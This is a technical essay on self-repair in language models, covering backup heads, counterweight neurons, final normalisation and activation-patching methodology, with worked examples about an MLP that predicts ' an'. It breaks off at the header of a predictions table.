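In Pythia-160M, the neuron that contributed most to self-repair on a given token usually wrote against the correct token in the intact model and did so less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. The MLP layer containing such a neuron usually helped the correct token overall. So even if MLP 33's total write favoured " an", it could still contain neurons that oppose MLP 31.

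Different neurons did the repair on different prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each token. No neuron was among the ten for more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that mostly cancelled out.

Rushing and Nanda also suggested that backup heads may not have developed to serve as backups. Several heads may be able to do the same job, with the earliest one doing it and its output suppressing the others. In support of this, they found that the backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text when nothing has been ablated. The backup heads also started copying names when they received the residual stream that normally reaches the name movers. In GPT-2 Medium, adding one head's output to its own input reduced what it wrote, and adding more reduced it further.

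### Changing one neuron by degrees

An ablation compares only two states, so it can't show whether a later component switches on when the signal disappears or was responding to the signal all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, addressed this by changing a signal gradually. They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, and they kept only the pairs for which the model judged both statements correctly.

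In each model they identified a core of one or two MLP neurons that strongly supported the correct verdict. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement. They set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

and called $\lambda$ the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its ordinary value, at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between the two statements, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has its value on the partner statement. An ordinary patch between the two prompts is therefore the dose $-1$.

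At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron, $r$, contributed to the correct verdict. They did this by replacing the later neuron's activation with the one it had on the partner statement, with the core also shifted by the same dose there. Between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = -1$, the contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The intercept, $\text{own}_r$, is the neuron's contribution when the core's signal is neutral, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope, $\gamma_r$, shows how the neuron responds to the core. A relay has a positive slope and a counterweight has a negative one.

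Of 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. Most of the directions discussed are single neurons, but some are parts of an attention head's output.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. Predictions were typically off by no more than 9% of the neuron's response range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. The responses levelled off past −1, so the law applies only between a neuron's ordinary value and its value on the partner statement.

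Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma strongly offsets the core's effect. In the ordinary run, it lowered the margin for the correct verdict by an average of 1.07 logits. When the core took its values from the partner statement, the neuron raised that margin by 0.54. Its contribution moved steadily in one direction as the dose changed, although a researcher using only ablation would probably describe the neuron as a backup that took over.

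### How much the core carries

Ahmad and colleagues report that the core carried 52.7% to 56.6% of the total effect, which is on a different scale from the 49% recovery at MLP 31. Their total effect is the margin for "true" on the true statement plus the margin for "false" on the false one, which equals the gap in logit difference between the two runs. Swapping the core's values changes both runs, so the percentage adds the effect of a restoring patch to that of a removing patch. If the core accounted for the entire gap, swapping its values would make each run behave like the other, and the percentage would be 200%.

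Halving the figures puts them on Miller and Neo's scale. On average, the swap moved each run 26% to 28% of the way to its partner, much less than neuron 892's 50%.

### Opposition before any ablation

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which is that the later neurons are already coupled to the core in the intact model and ablation only reveals the coupling. They found that the later neurons' contribution changes steadily as the signal weakens, whereas a backup that switched on when the signal disappeared should contribute about the same amount until some threshold and then more. Rushing and Nanda's anti-erasure neurons fit this account, since most of them were already lowering the correct token's logit before any ablation.

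A counterweight's total contribution need not be negative, so backup name movers can be counterweights even though many contribute little in the intact model. If $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, the component contributes nothing at the ordinary dose, 1 at the midpoint and 2 after a full swap. It would look inactive until someone changed the signal it responds to. Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on GPT-2 Small's name task. It held for seven of the ten heads they could reach, and all seven were counterweights.

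The dose can also explain some of the noise in earlier studies. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on one prompt and 2 on its partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2, which goes beyond the partner's value. If the activations were 6 and 5, the same ablation would be a dose of −11. Zeroing a neuron can therefore be a moderate change on one prompt and an extreme one on another, so the measured repair will vary even if the coupling is constant.

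This probably isn't the whole explanation. Rushing and Nanda found that the neurons doing the repair changed from prompt to prompt, while Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one token position, where the same neurons could plausibly be involved each time. The coupling could be fixed within a task and still involve different neurons on other text. A good straight-line fit on a true-or-false task also doesn't show that all self-repair is linear.

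The choice of components also limits the findings. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose output weights clearly promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity. They did this before running any doses, so they could not choose only the directions that supported the law. But components with less readable weights could behave differently, and Ahmad and colleagues say that the ratio of counterweights to relays is specific to their selection.

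Some evidence also suggests that the effects are not a simple sum of independent couplings. In models with two core neurons, changing both at a low dose sometimes moved later neurons by more than the sum of the effects of changing each alone. The identified counterweights restored only about 6% to 11% of the margin that the intervention had removed in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and 11% to 27% in the versions without instruction tuning. These figures are far below the 70% that McGrath and colleagues measured, although they ablated whole layers and counted every later response.

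The weights connecting the neurons give the claim some further support. The more closely a core neuron's output weights aligned with a later neuron's input weights, the larger the later neuron's slope tended to be (rank correlation 0.73 across the four models). However, this alignment predicted the later neuron's ordinary contribution about as well as it predicted the slope. It suggests which neurons interact strongly but doesn't predict whether a neuron will be a counterweight or a relay.

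I find the claim that some opposition exists before ablation convincing, and the claim that it accounts for self-repair in general much less so.

### What a counterweight does to a restoring patch

A counterweight has a negative response $r_m$ in the recovery formula. When the patch adds the " an" signal from the apple run, the counterweight writes more " a", or less " an", than it did in the ordinary lemon run.

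A later layer that cancels part of the patched signal doesn't always lower the recovery score, because it also cancels part of that signal in the apple run. Suppose MLP 31 writes +1 in the apple run and 0 in the lemon run, a later layer cancels half of what MLP 31 writes, and no other layer differs between the runs. The apple run and the patched run both end at 0.5, and the lemon run ends at 0. Recovery is therefore 100%, even though the later layer halved the patch's effect.

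A counterweight lowers recovery when the runs also differ for reasons other than MLP 31 and it opposes MLP 31 more strongly than it opposes those other differences. Suppose, for example, that the layers before MLP 31 also write +1 on the apple prompt and 0 on the lemon prompt. The table compares several possible later layers. Each cell gives the numbers for the apple, lemon and patched runs, in that order.

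| Later layer | Its write | Final logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 1 | 50% |
| Cancels half of MLP 31's write only | −0.5, 0, −0.5 | 1.5, 0, 0.5 | 33% |
| Cancels half of everything written so far | −1, 0, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0.5 | 50% |
| Writes " a" on the lemon prompt and ignores the patch | 0, −1, −1 | 2, −1, 0 | 33% |

A layer that reduces the whole logit difference by a fixed fraction leaves the score unchanged. General damping of confident predictions, one possible purpose of late suppression, would therefore not explain the 49% by itself. The opposing effect has to be selective, or be stronger in the lemon context than in the apple context.

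The Gemma neuron gives a rough size for this effect. Its two contributions imply a slope of about −0.8 logits. The gap between the true and false runs was 9.5 logits, and patching the core recovered an average of 27% of it. If the responses are linear, removing this neuron's reaction to the patch would add about 0.8 logits to the amount recovered. But the neuron also narrows the original gap by about 1.07 logits, so holding it constant in every run would raise recovery only to about 32%. This is an estimate from the published figures, not an experiment that Ahmad and colleagues ran. It suggests that a single strong opposing neuron lowers recovery by about five percentage points here, whereas relays would raise it.

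Miller's guess about MLP 33 corresponds to the last row of the table. A layer that counteracts MLP 31 writes more " a" in response to the patch. If it does nothing else, it also writes more " a" on the apple prompt than on the lemon prompt, which is the opposite of Miller's guess.

The two explanations can give the same recovery score, as in the 33% rows, but the logit lens readings should differ. A strong counterweight would move the reading back towards " a" after MLP 31 in the apple run, unless another layer hid the change. An unresponsive MLP 33 could leave no sign in the readings.

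MLP 33 could also do both. Its neurons might write " a" in response to the lemon and a little more " a" in response to the restored " an" signal. Its total response to the patch could then be small even if several neurons reacted strongly, because the relays and counterweights would partly cancel each other.

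## Final normalisation, cancelling neurons and the choice of patch

Part of the gap between a lens reading and a recovery score can arise even if no later attention or MLP layer responds to the patch. The final normalisation rescales the whole residual stream, so changing one component's output can change the logit contribution of every other component.

### How a change of scale changes the logits

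Rushing and Nanda worked out the size of this effect for the simplest case, an attention head whose output goes straight to the end of the model. Let $r$ be the final stream, $S$ its scale, and $v$ the output vector of the correct token. Ablating the head changes the stream by $\Delta h$ and the scale to $S'$. Leaving aside the learned constant $b$, the logit is $v \cdot r / S$ before the ablation and $v \cdot (r + \Delta h)/S'$ after it. Rushing and Nanda measure direct effects at the original scale, so the change in the head's direct effect is $\Delta\text{DE} = v \cdot \Delta h / S$. The new logit is then

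$$\text{logit}' = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE})$$

and subtracting the old logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The second term is the loss we would expect from removing the head, slightly rescaled. The first term applies to the entire original logit, most of which came from other components. If the ablation shrinks the stream, $S'$ is smaller than $S$, so the first term is positive when the original logit is positive.

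Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head lowers the scale from 10 to 9.8. The ratio $S/S'$ is about 1.02, so the first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offset almost 40% of the head's contribution, even though no other component's output changed.

Ablation tends to shrink the stream because a head that supports the answer often writes in the same direction as other components. Output from an unrelated text is unlikely to line up with the stream in this way. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Attention and MLP layers run in parallel in this model, so only the final normalisation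 comes after a head in the last layer. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting it.

### Two estimates of its size

In their introduction, Rushing and Nanda attribute "possibly 30%" of self-repair to normalisation, but they calculated this figure as a share of the head's direct effect. They took the self-repair left after subtracting the changes in later heads and MLPs, divided it by the head's direct effect on each token, and limited each result to between 0 and 100%. Without these limits, extreme values dominated the averages.

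Normalisation's share of the direct effect can be quite different from its share of the self-repair. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and self-repair restores 0.6, of which normalisation supplies 0.3, then normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda describe their 30% figure as directional, so it is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of its exact size.

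Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller number in their dose study, which measured the final scale on 50 pairs of statements in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. If normalisation were the only thing that changed, it would multiply every later neuron's contribution by $S/S'$. For one strongly responding neuron in each model, this factor explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, and at most 0.6% at the dose of an ordinary swap. In half of the cases, it predicted a change in the wrong direction. It also can't explain why these neurons went from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign.

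The two estimates are compatible because both the interventions and the quantities differ. Rushing and Nanda ablated heads, while Ahmad and colleagues swapped a neuron's activation for its value on a partner statement. If $w$ is that neuron's output weights and $\delta$ the change in its activation, the squared length of the stream becomes

$$\lVert r + \delta w \rVert^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 + 2\delta\,(r \cdot w) + \delta^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$$

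The middle term is negative when the new signal opposes the stream's existing direction. The last term is always positive and grows with the square of the change. A small swap can therefore shorten the stream, while a larger one lengthens it. For ordinary swaps, $S/S'$ stayed within 3% of 1 except on Gemma's false statements, where it was 1.08.

Rushing and Nanda's formula also multiplies the change in scale by the whole logit, whereas Ahmad and colleagues multiplied it by one neuron's contribution. A 2% increase in scale adds 0.2 to a logit of 10, but it changes a contribution of −1.42 by less than 0.03. The 4.5% is therefore not a share of all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result doesn't apply to interventions that delete a component.

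### Normalisation on the lemon prompt

Miller and Neo's patch resembles a swap more than a deletion, because the new output comes from a matched prompt. They scored it by logit difference, so the first term of the formula multiplies $S/S' - 1$ by the gap between the two logits, and that gap can be small even when both logits are large.

In the earlier invented example, the apple run ends at +1, the lemon run at −2, and the patched run at −0.53. If the patch also changed the scale so that $S/S'$ was 1.08, the patched logit difference would move to about −0.57 and recovery would fall from 49% to 48%.

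Normalisation would need a far larger effect to explain the whole shortfall. The lemon run's logit difference is negative, so a recovery of 49% puts the patched run at less than 49% of the apple run's logit difference. If the patch restored everything the apple run had written along the logit axis and only the scale differed, the patched run's scale would have to be more than twice the apple run's (assuming the constant $b$ is small). In the dose study, $S/S'$ stayed between 0.89 and 1.16 even when Ahmad and colleagues pushed the neurons far past their ordinary values. A whole MLP layer could change the scale more than one or two neurons do, but neuron 892 alone produces almost the same shortfall.

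Some neurons affect the output mainly through the normalisation scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies a group in the last layer called entropy neurons, which have large output weights but little direct effect on any particular token's logit. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits, and entropy neurons write almost entirely along them. This increases the stream's norm, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. The model becomes less confident but usually keeps the same top token.

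Stolfo and colleagues measured this by replacing each neuron's activation with its average and recording the change in the model's loss, first with the scale free to change and then with it frozen. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained with the scale frozen, and direct logit attribution would assign almost no effect to such neurons.

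Entropy neurons could lower the recovery score if they were more active in the patched run than in the apple run, perhaps because the mixture of apple and lemon signals made the model less certain. They would then be later components responding to the patch, although they would write very little along the logit axis.

The result for random neurons suggests that most neurons have little effect through the scale, but neuron 892 may not be typical. Stolfo and colleagues note that a neuron with large weights that boosts one logit can also change the scale a lot.

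### How one neuron can beat its layer

Patching neuron 892 recovered 50%, a point more than patching all of MLP 31. With the scale fixed, the layer's direct effect is a sum over its neurons:

$$\frac{v \cdot (m_a - m_l)}{\sigma} = \sum_j \frac{(a_j - a'_j)\,(v \cdot w_j)}{\sigma}$$

Here $v$ is again the logit axis, $a_j$ and $a'_j$ are neuron $j$'s activations on the apple and lemon prompts, and $w_j$ is its output weight vector. A term is negative if changing the fruit makes that neuron push more towards " a". If later layers respond roughly in proportion, the recovery scores add up in the same way. Neuron 892 contributes 50 points, and the layer's other 5,119 neurons together contribute about −1. Both published scores are rounded, so the other neurons' total could be anywhere from −2 to 0.

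The other neurons' total of −1 could be the sum of many small effects that nearly cancel. Suppose 1,000 of them recover 0.02 points each and another 1,050 lose 0.02 points each. The two groups contribute +20 and −21 points, although no single neuron would stand out on a graph. Leaving the helpful group unpatched would lower the layer's recovery from 49% to 29%. Miller's description of the rest of the layer as "entirely unhelpful" is accurate for the sum but may not be for the individual neurons.

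Rushing and Nanda's head ablations caused cancellation like this in the last MLP. In the four models they tested, roughly 60% of its neurons barely changed. The changes in the other 40% were mostly small and opposed one another, but their absolute values added up to a large total. In one model, the 1,000 neurons that repaired the most accounted for only about half of the total change. These are responses to an ablation, not differences between two prompts, so they show only that such cancellation is common enough to expect at MLP 31.

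Cancellation explains why the layer scores slightly below its best neuron, but it accounts for only about one of the 51 missing points. The other 50 are missing even when only neuron 892 is patched.

### Different prompts, different scores

Replacing "apple" with "lemon" is one way to make a corrupted run. Another is to add random noise to the vectors of the important tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with token replacement and was two to five times lower across group sizes. Noise also gave more concentrated results in GPT-2 Large.

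The pattern does not always hold. Token replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and the two methods gave nearly the same results for multiplication.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, the name movers normally gave the correct name 58% of their attention. With noise on the repeated name, they split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name recovered 104% of the logit difference after token replacement, but only 49% after noise. This shows that a recovery of about half can come from the corruption method. Miller and Neo's score is also 49%, but they used token replacement, so this problem does not affect it.

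The choice of token to replace matters too. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second mention of the repeated name with the other name, patching identified at most one of the three name movers. This replacement changes which name is the answer but keeps both names in the sentence. When they instead replaced the earlier mentions of both names with random names, nearly every version of the method identified all three.

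### Probability and logit difference

Miller and Neo could also have scored the patch by the probability of " an". Suppose " an" and " a" are the only possible tokens. If the apple and lemon runs end at logit differences of +1 and −2, a patch that recovers 49% of the gap in logit difference recovers 41% of the gap in probability. If they end at +0.6 and −6, it recovers only 9%. In the second case, the patch moves the logit difference about halfway between the two runs, but the logit of " an" is still so far below that of " a" that its probability hardly rises.

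Measuring in probability instead of logit difference can also change which token positions seem important. In the factual prompts with token replacement, Zhang and Nanda separately summed the effects of patching MLPs at the last subject token and at the middle subject tokens. The last token's total was 4.33 times the middle tokens' total in probability and 1.22 times in logit difference. With noise instead of token replacement, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the two metrics disagreed about which position mattered more. Position should matter less for MLP 31 than for an early layer, because only four attention layers remain to carry its output from earlier tokens to the last one.

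Components that oppose the answer are especially easy to miss when the metric is probability. In the name task, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two heads that suppress the correct name lowered it by 0.022, which was below Zhang and Nanda's detection threshold. Logit difference detected both heads. A search for a component that opposes " an" in the lemon run would face the same limit.

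### One layer or several

Many studies of factual recall patch several neighbouring layers at once (sliding window patching). Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. When they corrupted the prompt with noise and measured effects by probability, the peak effect of joint patching was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the corresponding sum for windows of three, five and ten layers respectively. In their other settings, the peak was usually at least 20% higher with joint patching than with the sum.

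Zhang and Nanda suggest that a joint patch stops corrupted information from re-entering between the patched layers, and that several layers may together complete a computation that none can complete alone. A high score for a window that includes MLP 31 would therefore measure the effect of the whole window. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers, as Miller and Neo did. Zhang and Nanda tested only restoring patches, so their comparisons don't show how much these choices affect removing patches.

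Ahmad and colleagues extend the concern to ablation, where the replacement value determines how much of the signal remains. If a reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, mean ablation leaves a neuron halfway between its two values on average. If three quarters of the statements have the same verdict as the prompt, half of the neuron's signal remains. In ordinary text, " a" is far more common than " an", so replacing neuron 892's activation with its average over such text would probably have much the same effect as replacing it with its activation on the lemon prompt.

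## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

We can't tell from the 49% score alone whether later layers, earlier layers or the final normalisation caused the shortfall, but we could find out with a short series of measurements. The predictions here for MLPs 31 and 33 come from the recovery formula, not from observed runs.

### Comparing three runs layer by layer

The first step would be direct logit attribution for all 72 attention and MLP layers on the apple and lemon prompts, using the same normalisation scale for both. Subtracting each layer's lemon value from its apple value shows how much of the gap between the runs comes from that layer. If just over half of the gap comes from layers before MLP 31, that would be enough to explain the whole shortfall. Miller's guess can be right only if there is a clear difference at MLP 33. Recording the two logits separately also helps, because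 the logit difference changes in the same way whether MLP 33 raises " a" or lowers " an".

The next step is to repeat the attribution in the lemon run with MLP 31 patched. Subtracting the values from the ordinary lemon run gives each later layer's response to the patch. In the notation of the recovery formula, MLP 33 accounts for $c - k - r$ of the missing logits. If Miller's guess is right, $c - k$ should be large and the response $r$ should be near zero.

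Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used this kind of accounting to study why compression harms large language models more than small ones. They gave models the name task, ablated the attention heads that retrieve the correct name, and split the result into

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution that the ablation removed, and $H$ is the actual fall in the logit difference. $R$ is the change in what the copy suppression heads write, $B$ is the change in what all other heads and MLPs write, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

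When ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, the logit difference fell by 0.97 logits less than the direct contribution that was removed. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits of this gap and the other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The terms added up to within 0.004 logits, so the accounting works well in a close relative of GPT-2 Large.

The accounting shows which components changed, but not why. The results also varied with model size. When the ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, Pythia-410M compensated for all of it, while in Pythia-12B about 0.38 logits of the loss remained. Measurements on a smaller or larger model therefore can't replace measurements on GPT-2 Large.

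Gupta and colleagues also found a reason not to rely on the logit lens for this comparison. In the four smallest of their six Pythia models, the lens reading for the correct name rose above its final value and then fell. Suppression by later layers could not alone account for the fall, because the lens also rescales the stream at every layer. The peak disappeared when they compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name. A drop in the lens reading on the apple prompt after MLP 31 is therefore weak evidence of a counterweight unless attribution at a fixed scale also shows it.

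### Isolating a single route

Path patching MLP 31 to the logits alone measures its direct effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes a simple way to do this. Just before the final normalisation in the corrupted run, the experimenter subtracts the component's corrupted output from the residual stream and adds its clean output. Every later layer has already run by then, so the swap cannot affect them.

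If this patch recovers 70% of the gap, the later layers must have removed 21 percentage points in the ordinary patch. If it recovers 30%, they must have added 19. If it recovers 49%, either the later layers did not respond or their responses cancelled out.

A different path patch can show whether MLP 33 reads MLP 31's output directly. Attention layer 32, MLP 32 and attention layer 33, which lie between them, could each pass the signal on in another form. The experimenter would give MLP 33 the lemon version of MLP 31's output while every other layer received the apple version. If MLP 33 then behaved as it does in the ordinary lemon run, its response to the full patch must depend on the direct connection.

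To measure how much MLP 33 contributes in this way, the experimenter has to include everything downstream of it. Hanna and colleagues faced the same problem in their greater-than study when they looked for components that acted through MLP 10. They patched MLP 10's direct route to the logits and its route through MLP 11 together, because MLP 10 used both.

Gupta and colleagues cut single connections across the Pythia models by removing the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads. The copy suppression heads suppressed the correct name less after this cut, so they must depend directly on the retrieval heads' output. The backup heads had contributed more to the correct name when the retrieval heads were fully ablated, but after the cut their contribution barely changed or fell slightly.

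The backup heads must therefore be responding to some wider change in the model. The experiment doesn't show what that change is, but it could be the retrieval signal after an intermediate layer has transformed it. Gupta and colleagues had already chosen the suppression heads from their weights and the backup heads from their response to ablation. That selection makes a response to ablation likely, but it doesn't determine what happens after a cut, so the difference between the groups is still informative.

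### Patching MLPs 31 and 33 together

Patching the two MLPs separately and then together gives the interaction between them:

$$I = R_{31,33} - R_{31} - R_{33}$$

Each $R$ is the recovery score after patching the MLPs in its subscript. When both are patched, MLP 33's output is fixed at its apple value, so it can't respond to MLP 31. The score for patching MLP 31 alone includes the effect of MLP 33's response. If the layers after MLP 33 react roughly linearly, $I$ is therefore that effect with its sign reversed. $I$ is negative if MLP 33 is a relay, positive if it is a counterweight, and zero if it doesn't respond to MLP 31.

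The table shows this calculation for a toy model. MLP 31 writes +1 on the apple prompt and 0 on the lemon prompt, and MLP 33 is the only other component that writes anything.

| MLP 33 | Its write: apple, lemon | Patch 31 | Patch 33 | Patch both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes " an" in parallel | +1, 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| Writes " a" on the lemon prompt and ignores MLP 31 | 0, −1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
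| Relays MLP 31 | +1, 0 | 100% | 50% | 100% | −50 points |
| Cancels half of MLP 31's write | −0.5, 0 | 100% | −100% | 100% | +100 points |

The joint patch recovers 100% in every row, so a full recovery can't show which layer was decisive. The increase from patching MLP 31 alone to patching both is more useful because it measures the part of MLP 33's difference that the MLP 31 patch did not reproduce. If Miller's guess is right, adding MLP 33 would raise the score well above 49%. The score would not rise at all if MLP 33 were a complete relay.

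Such an increase still wouldn't show that the difference began at MLP 33, because its apple output depends on what earlier layers wrote. If MLP 33 relays part of MLP 31's effect, patching MLP 33 alone counts that part as MLP 33's own.

Interactions can also arise in components that run after both patched layers. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) works through a toy example in which a later step multiplies two signals. If the signals are $p$ and $q$, and two interventions change them by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the product becomes

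$$(p + \delta_1)(q + \delta_2) = pq + q\delta_1 + p\delta_2 + \delta_1\delta_2$$

The last term appears only when both interventions are present. The two attention layers after MLP 33 can produce such a term because attention multiplies signals. A nonzero $I$ therefore justifies calling MLP 33 a relay or a counterweight only if it agrees with the layer's response measured by attribution.

Ablating a larger set of components can have a smaller joint effect. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that ablating all 144 attention heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit did.

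### Removing a circuit to find its backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses interactions between components to search for backups. The method removes a known set of components, ablates each remaining component in turn, and compares the damage with that from the same ablation in the intact model. A large increase in damage suggests that the component is a backup.

They tested this on the name task in GPT-2 Small, where the intact model favoured the correct name by 2.57 logits. Ablating the three name movers lowered this margin by 0.28, and ablating the eight known backups lowered it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven lowered it by 1.30, so the interaction between the two groups was 0.72 logits, which is larger than the sum of their separate effects (0.58).

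The method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone, but only four of the eight known backups were in its top eight. Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads that matched the name movers in depth, damage and effect on the output. Known backups then outranked other heads only 40% of the time, so the result depends on which circuit is removed, not just on how much damage this does.

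Direct logit attribution showed that removing the name movers raised the contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. The total contribution of the remaining 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. Measuring only the known backups would therefore miss about half of the heads' response, and measuring only MLP 33 after patching MLP 31 could similarly miss the response of other components.

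Someone has to specify the main components before the method can be used, and labelled backups exist only for this one circuit. On twelve other tests covering four groups of heads, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.12 with how much each head repaired. Gong and colleagues applied it to MLP neurons only to check that the code worked.

The method also couldn't confirm Miller's guess. If MLP 33 is unaffected by MLP 31, ablating MLP 33 does the same damage whether or not MLP 31 is present, so MLP 33's score is zero. The method could detect MLP 33 taking over from MLP 31, but that is a different explanation.

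### Holding later layers still

Another way to measure MLP 33's response is to patch MLP 31 while holding MLP 33 at its lemon output. Recovery will rise above 49% if MLP 33's response was reducing the patch's effect, and fall below 49% if it was adding to it. The change should match the interaction $I$ in sign and size, as long as the layers after MLP 33 respond roughly linearly.

Gupta and colleagues ran this kind of test on 2,000 name-task prompts. They ablated enough of the retrieval heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then held either the backup heads or both the backup and suppression heads at their original outputs. The table shows how much the logit difference fell in three of the six Pythia models.

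| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall with all responses allowed | Backup heads held | Backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the attention heads' combined direct response was only 0.09 logits, yet holding 19 backup heads increased the harm by 0.84. A small total response can therefore hide strong responses that cancel, or effects that pass through further layers. With both groups held, the harm was about twice the direct contribution removed, possibly because holding only the helpful heads leaves any harmful responses in place. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether cancellation explains their results. In GPT-2 Large, each later layer needs to be measured separately, and MLP 33 may need a separate measurement for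 each group of neurons.

The size of the effect can also be misleading. After removing the name movers from GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues held the eight known backups at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding eight heads that tended to be active alongside the name movers instead lowered it by 1.97. The larger loss shows that those heads matter in the damaged model, but only three of them were known backups.

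If MLP 33 doesn't respond to MLP 31, holding MLP 33 at its lemon output changes nothing. Miller's guess therefore predicts no effect here, so positive evidence for it would have to come from the joint patch.

### Fixing the scale and changing the prompts

To test the final normalisation, the experimenter would record its scale in the lemon run and use that scale in the apple and patched runs too. If rescaling caused the 49%, recovery should rise to nearly 100%.

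Gong and colleagues similarly fixed the scale at every normalisation step in GPT-2 Small. They first replayed the recorded values in an unchanged run and confirmed that the logits stayed within 0.001 of the originals. With the scales fixed, the known backup heads kept 81% of their increase in importance after the name movers were removed, so rescaling did not create the backup effect. Fixing the scales also separated the backup heads from other heads better, with a known backup ranking higher 98% of the time.

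MLP 33 reads the stream through its own LayerNorm, so patching MLP 31 could change MLP 33's output just by changing the scale of its input. Running the test once with only the last normalisation step fixed and once with every step fixed would separate this effect from the final rescaling.

A removing patch would show whether MLP 31's effect depends on the rest of the sentence. In the earlier notation, the interaction between the layer and its context is

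$$f_{\text{apple}}(m_a) - f_{\text{apple}}(m_l) - \big[f_{\text{lemon}}(m_a) - f_{\text{lemon}}(m_l)\big]$$

which is the loss from the removing patch minus the gain from the restoring patch. If putting the lemon output into the apple run cost 80% of the gap, MLP 31 would have a much stronger effect in the apple sentence than in the lemon sentence. That would fit a later layer that opposes " an" more strongly when the text is about a lemon.

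*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* suggests that the difference may be small for closely matched prompts. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two kinds of patch gave almost the same ranking of GPT-2 Small's attention heads (rank correlation 0.996). On the name task with unrelated names in the second prompt, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. The apple and lemon prompts also differ by one word, but these results are for attention heads, and a single MLP could behave differently.

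All of these tests need many prompt pairs, with other fruits and sentences. Dividing the average effect by the average gap, instead of averaging the individual scores, keeps pairs with tiny gaps from dominating the result.

Gupta and colleagues chose which heads to study using 1,000 prompts and measured the effects on 2,000 new ones. Their error estimates grouped prompts built from the same sentence template, since such prompts aren't independent. Fifty prompts that differ only in the fruit named in a sentence about climbing a tree would likewise be weaker evidence than fifty different sentences.

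### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts on average over such pairs if it alone applies. "Towards" means movement along the logit axis. A relay can't cause a shortfall, but it could make a shortfall look smaller.

| Test | Parallel write at MLP 33 | Relay at MLP 33 | Counterweight at MLP 33 | Final normalisation | Earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
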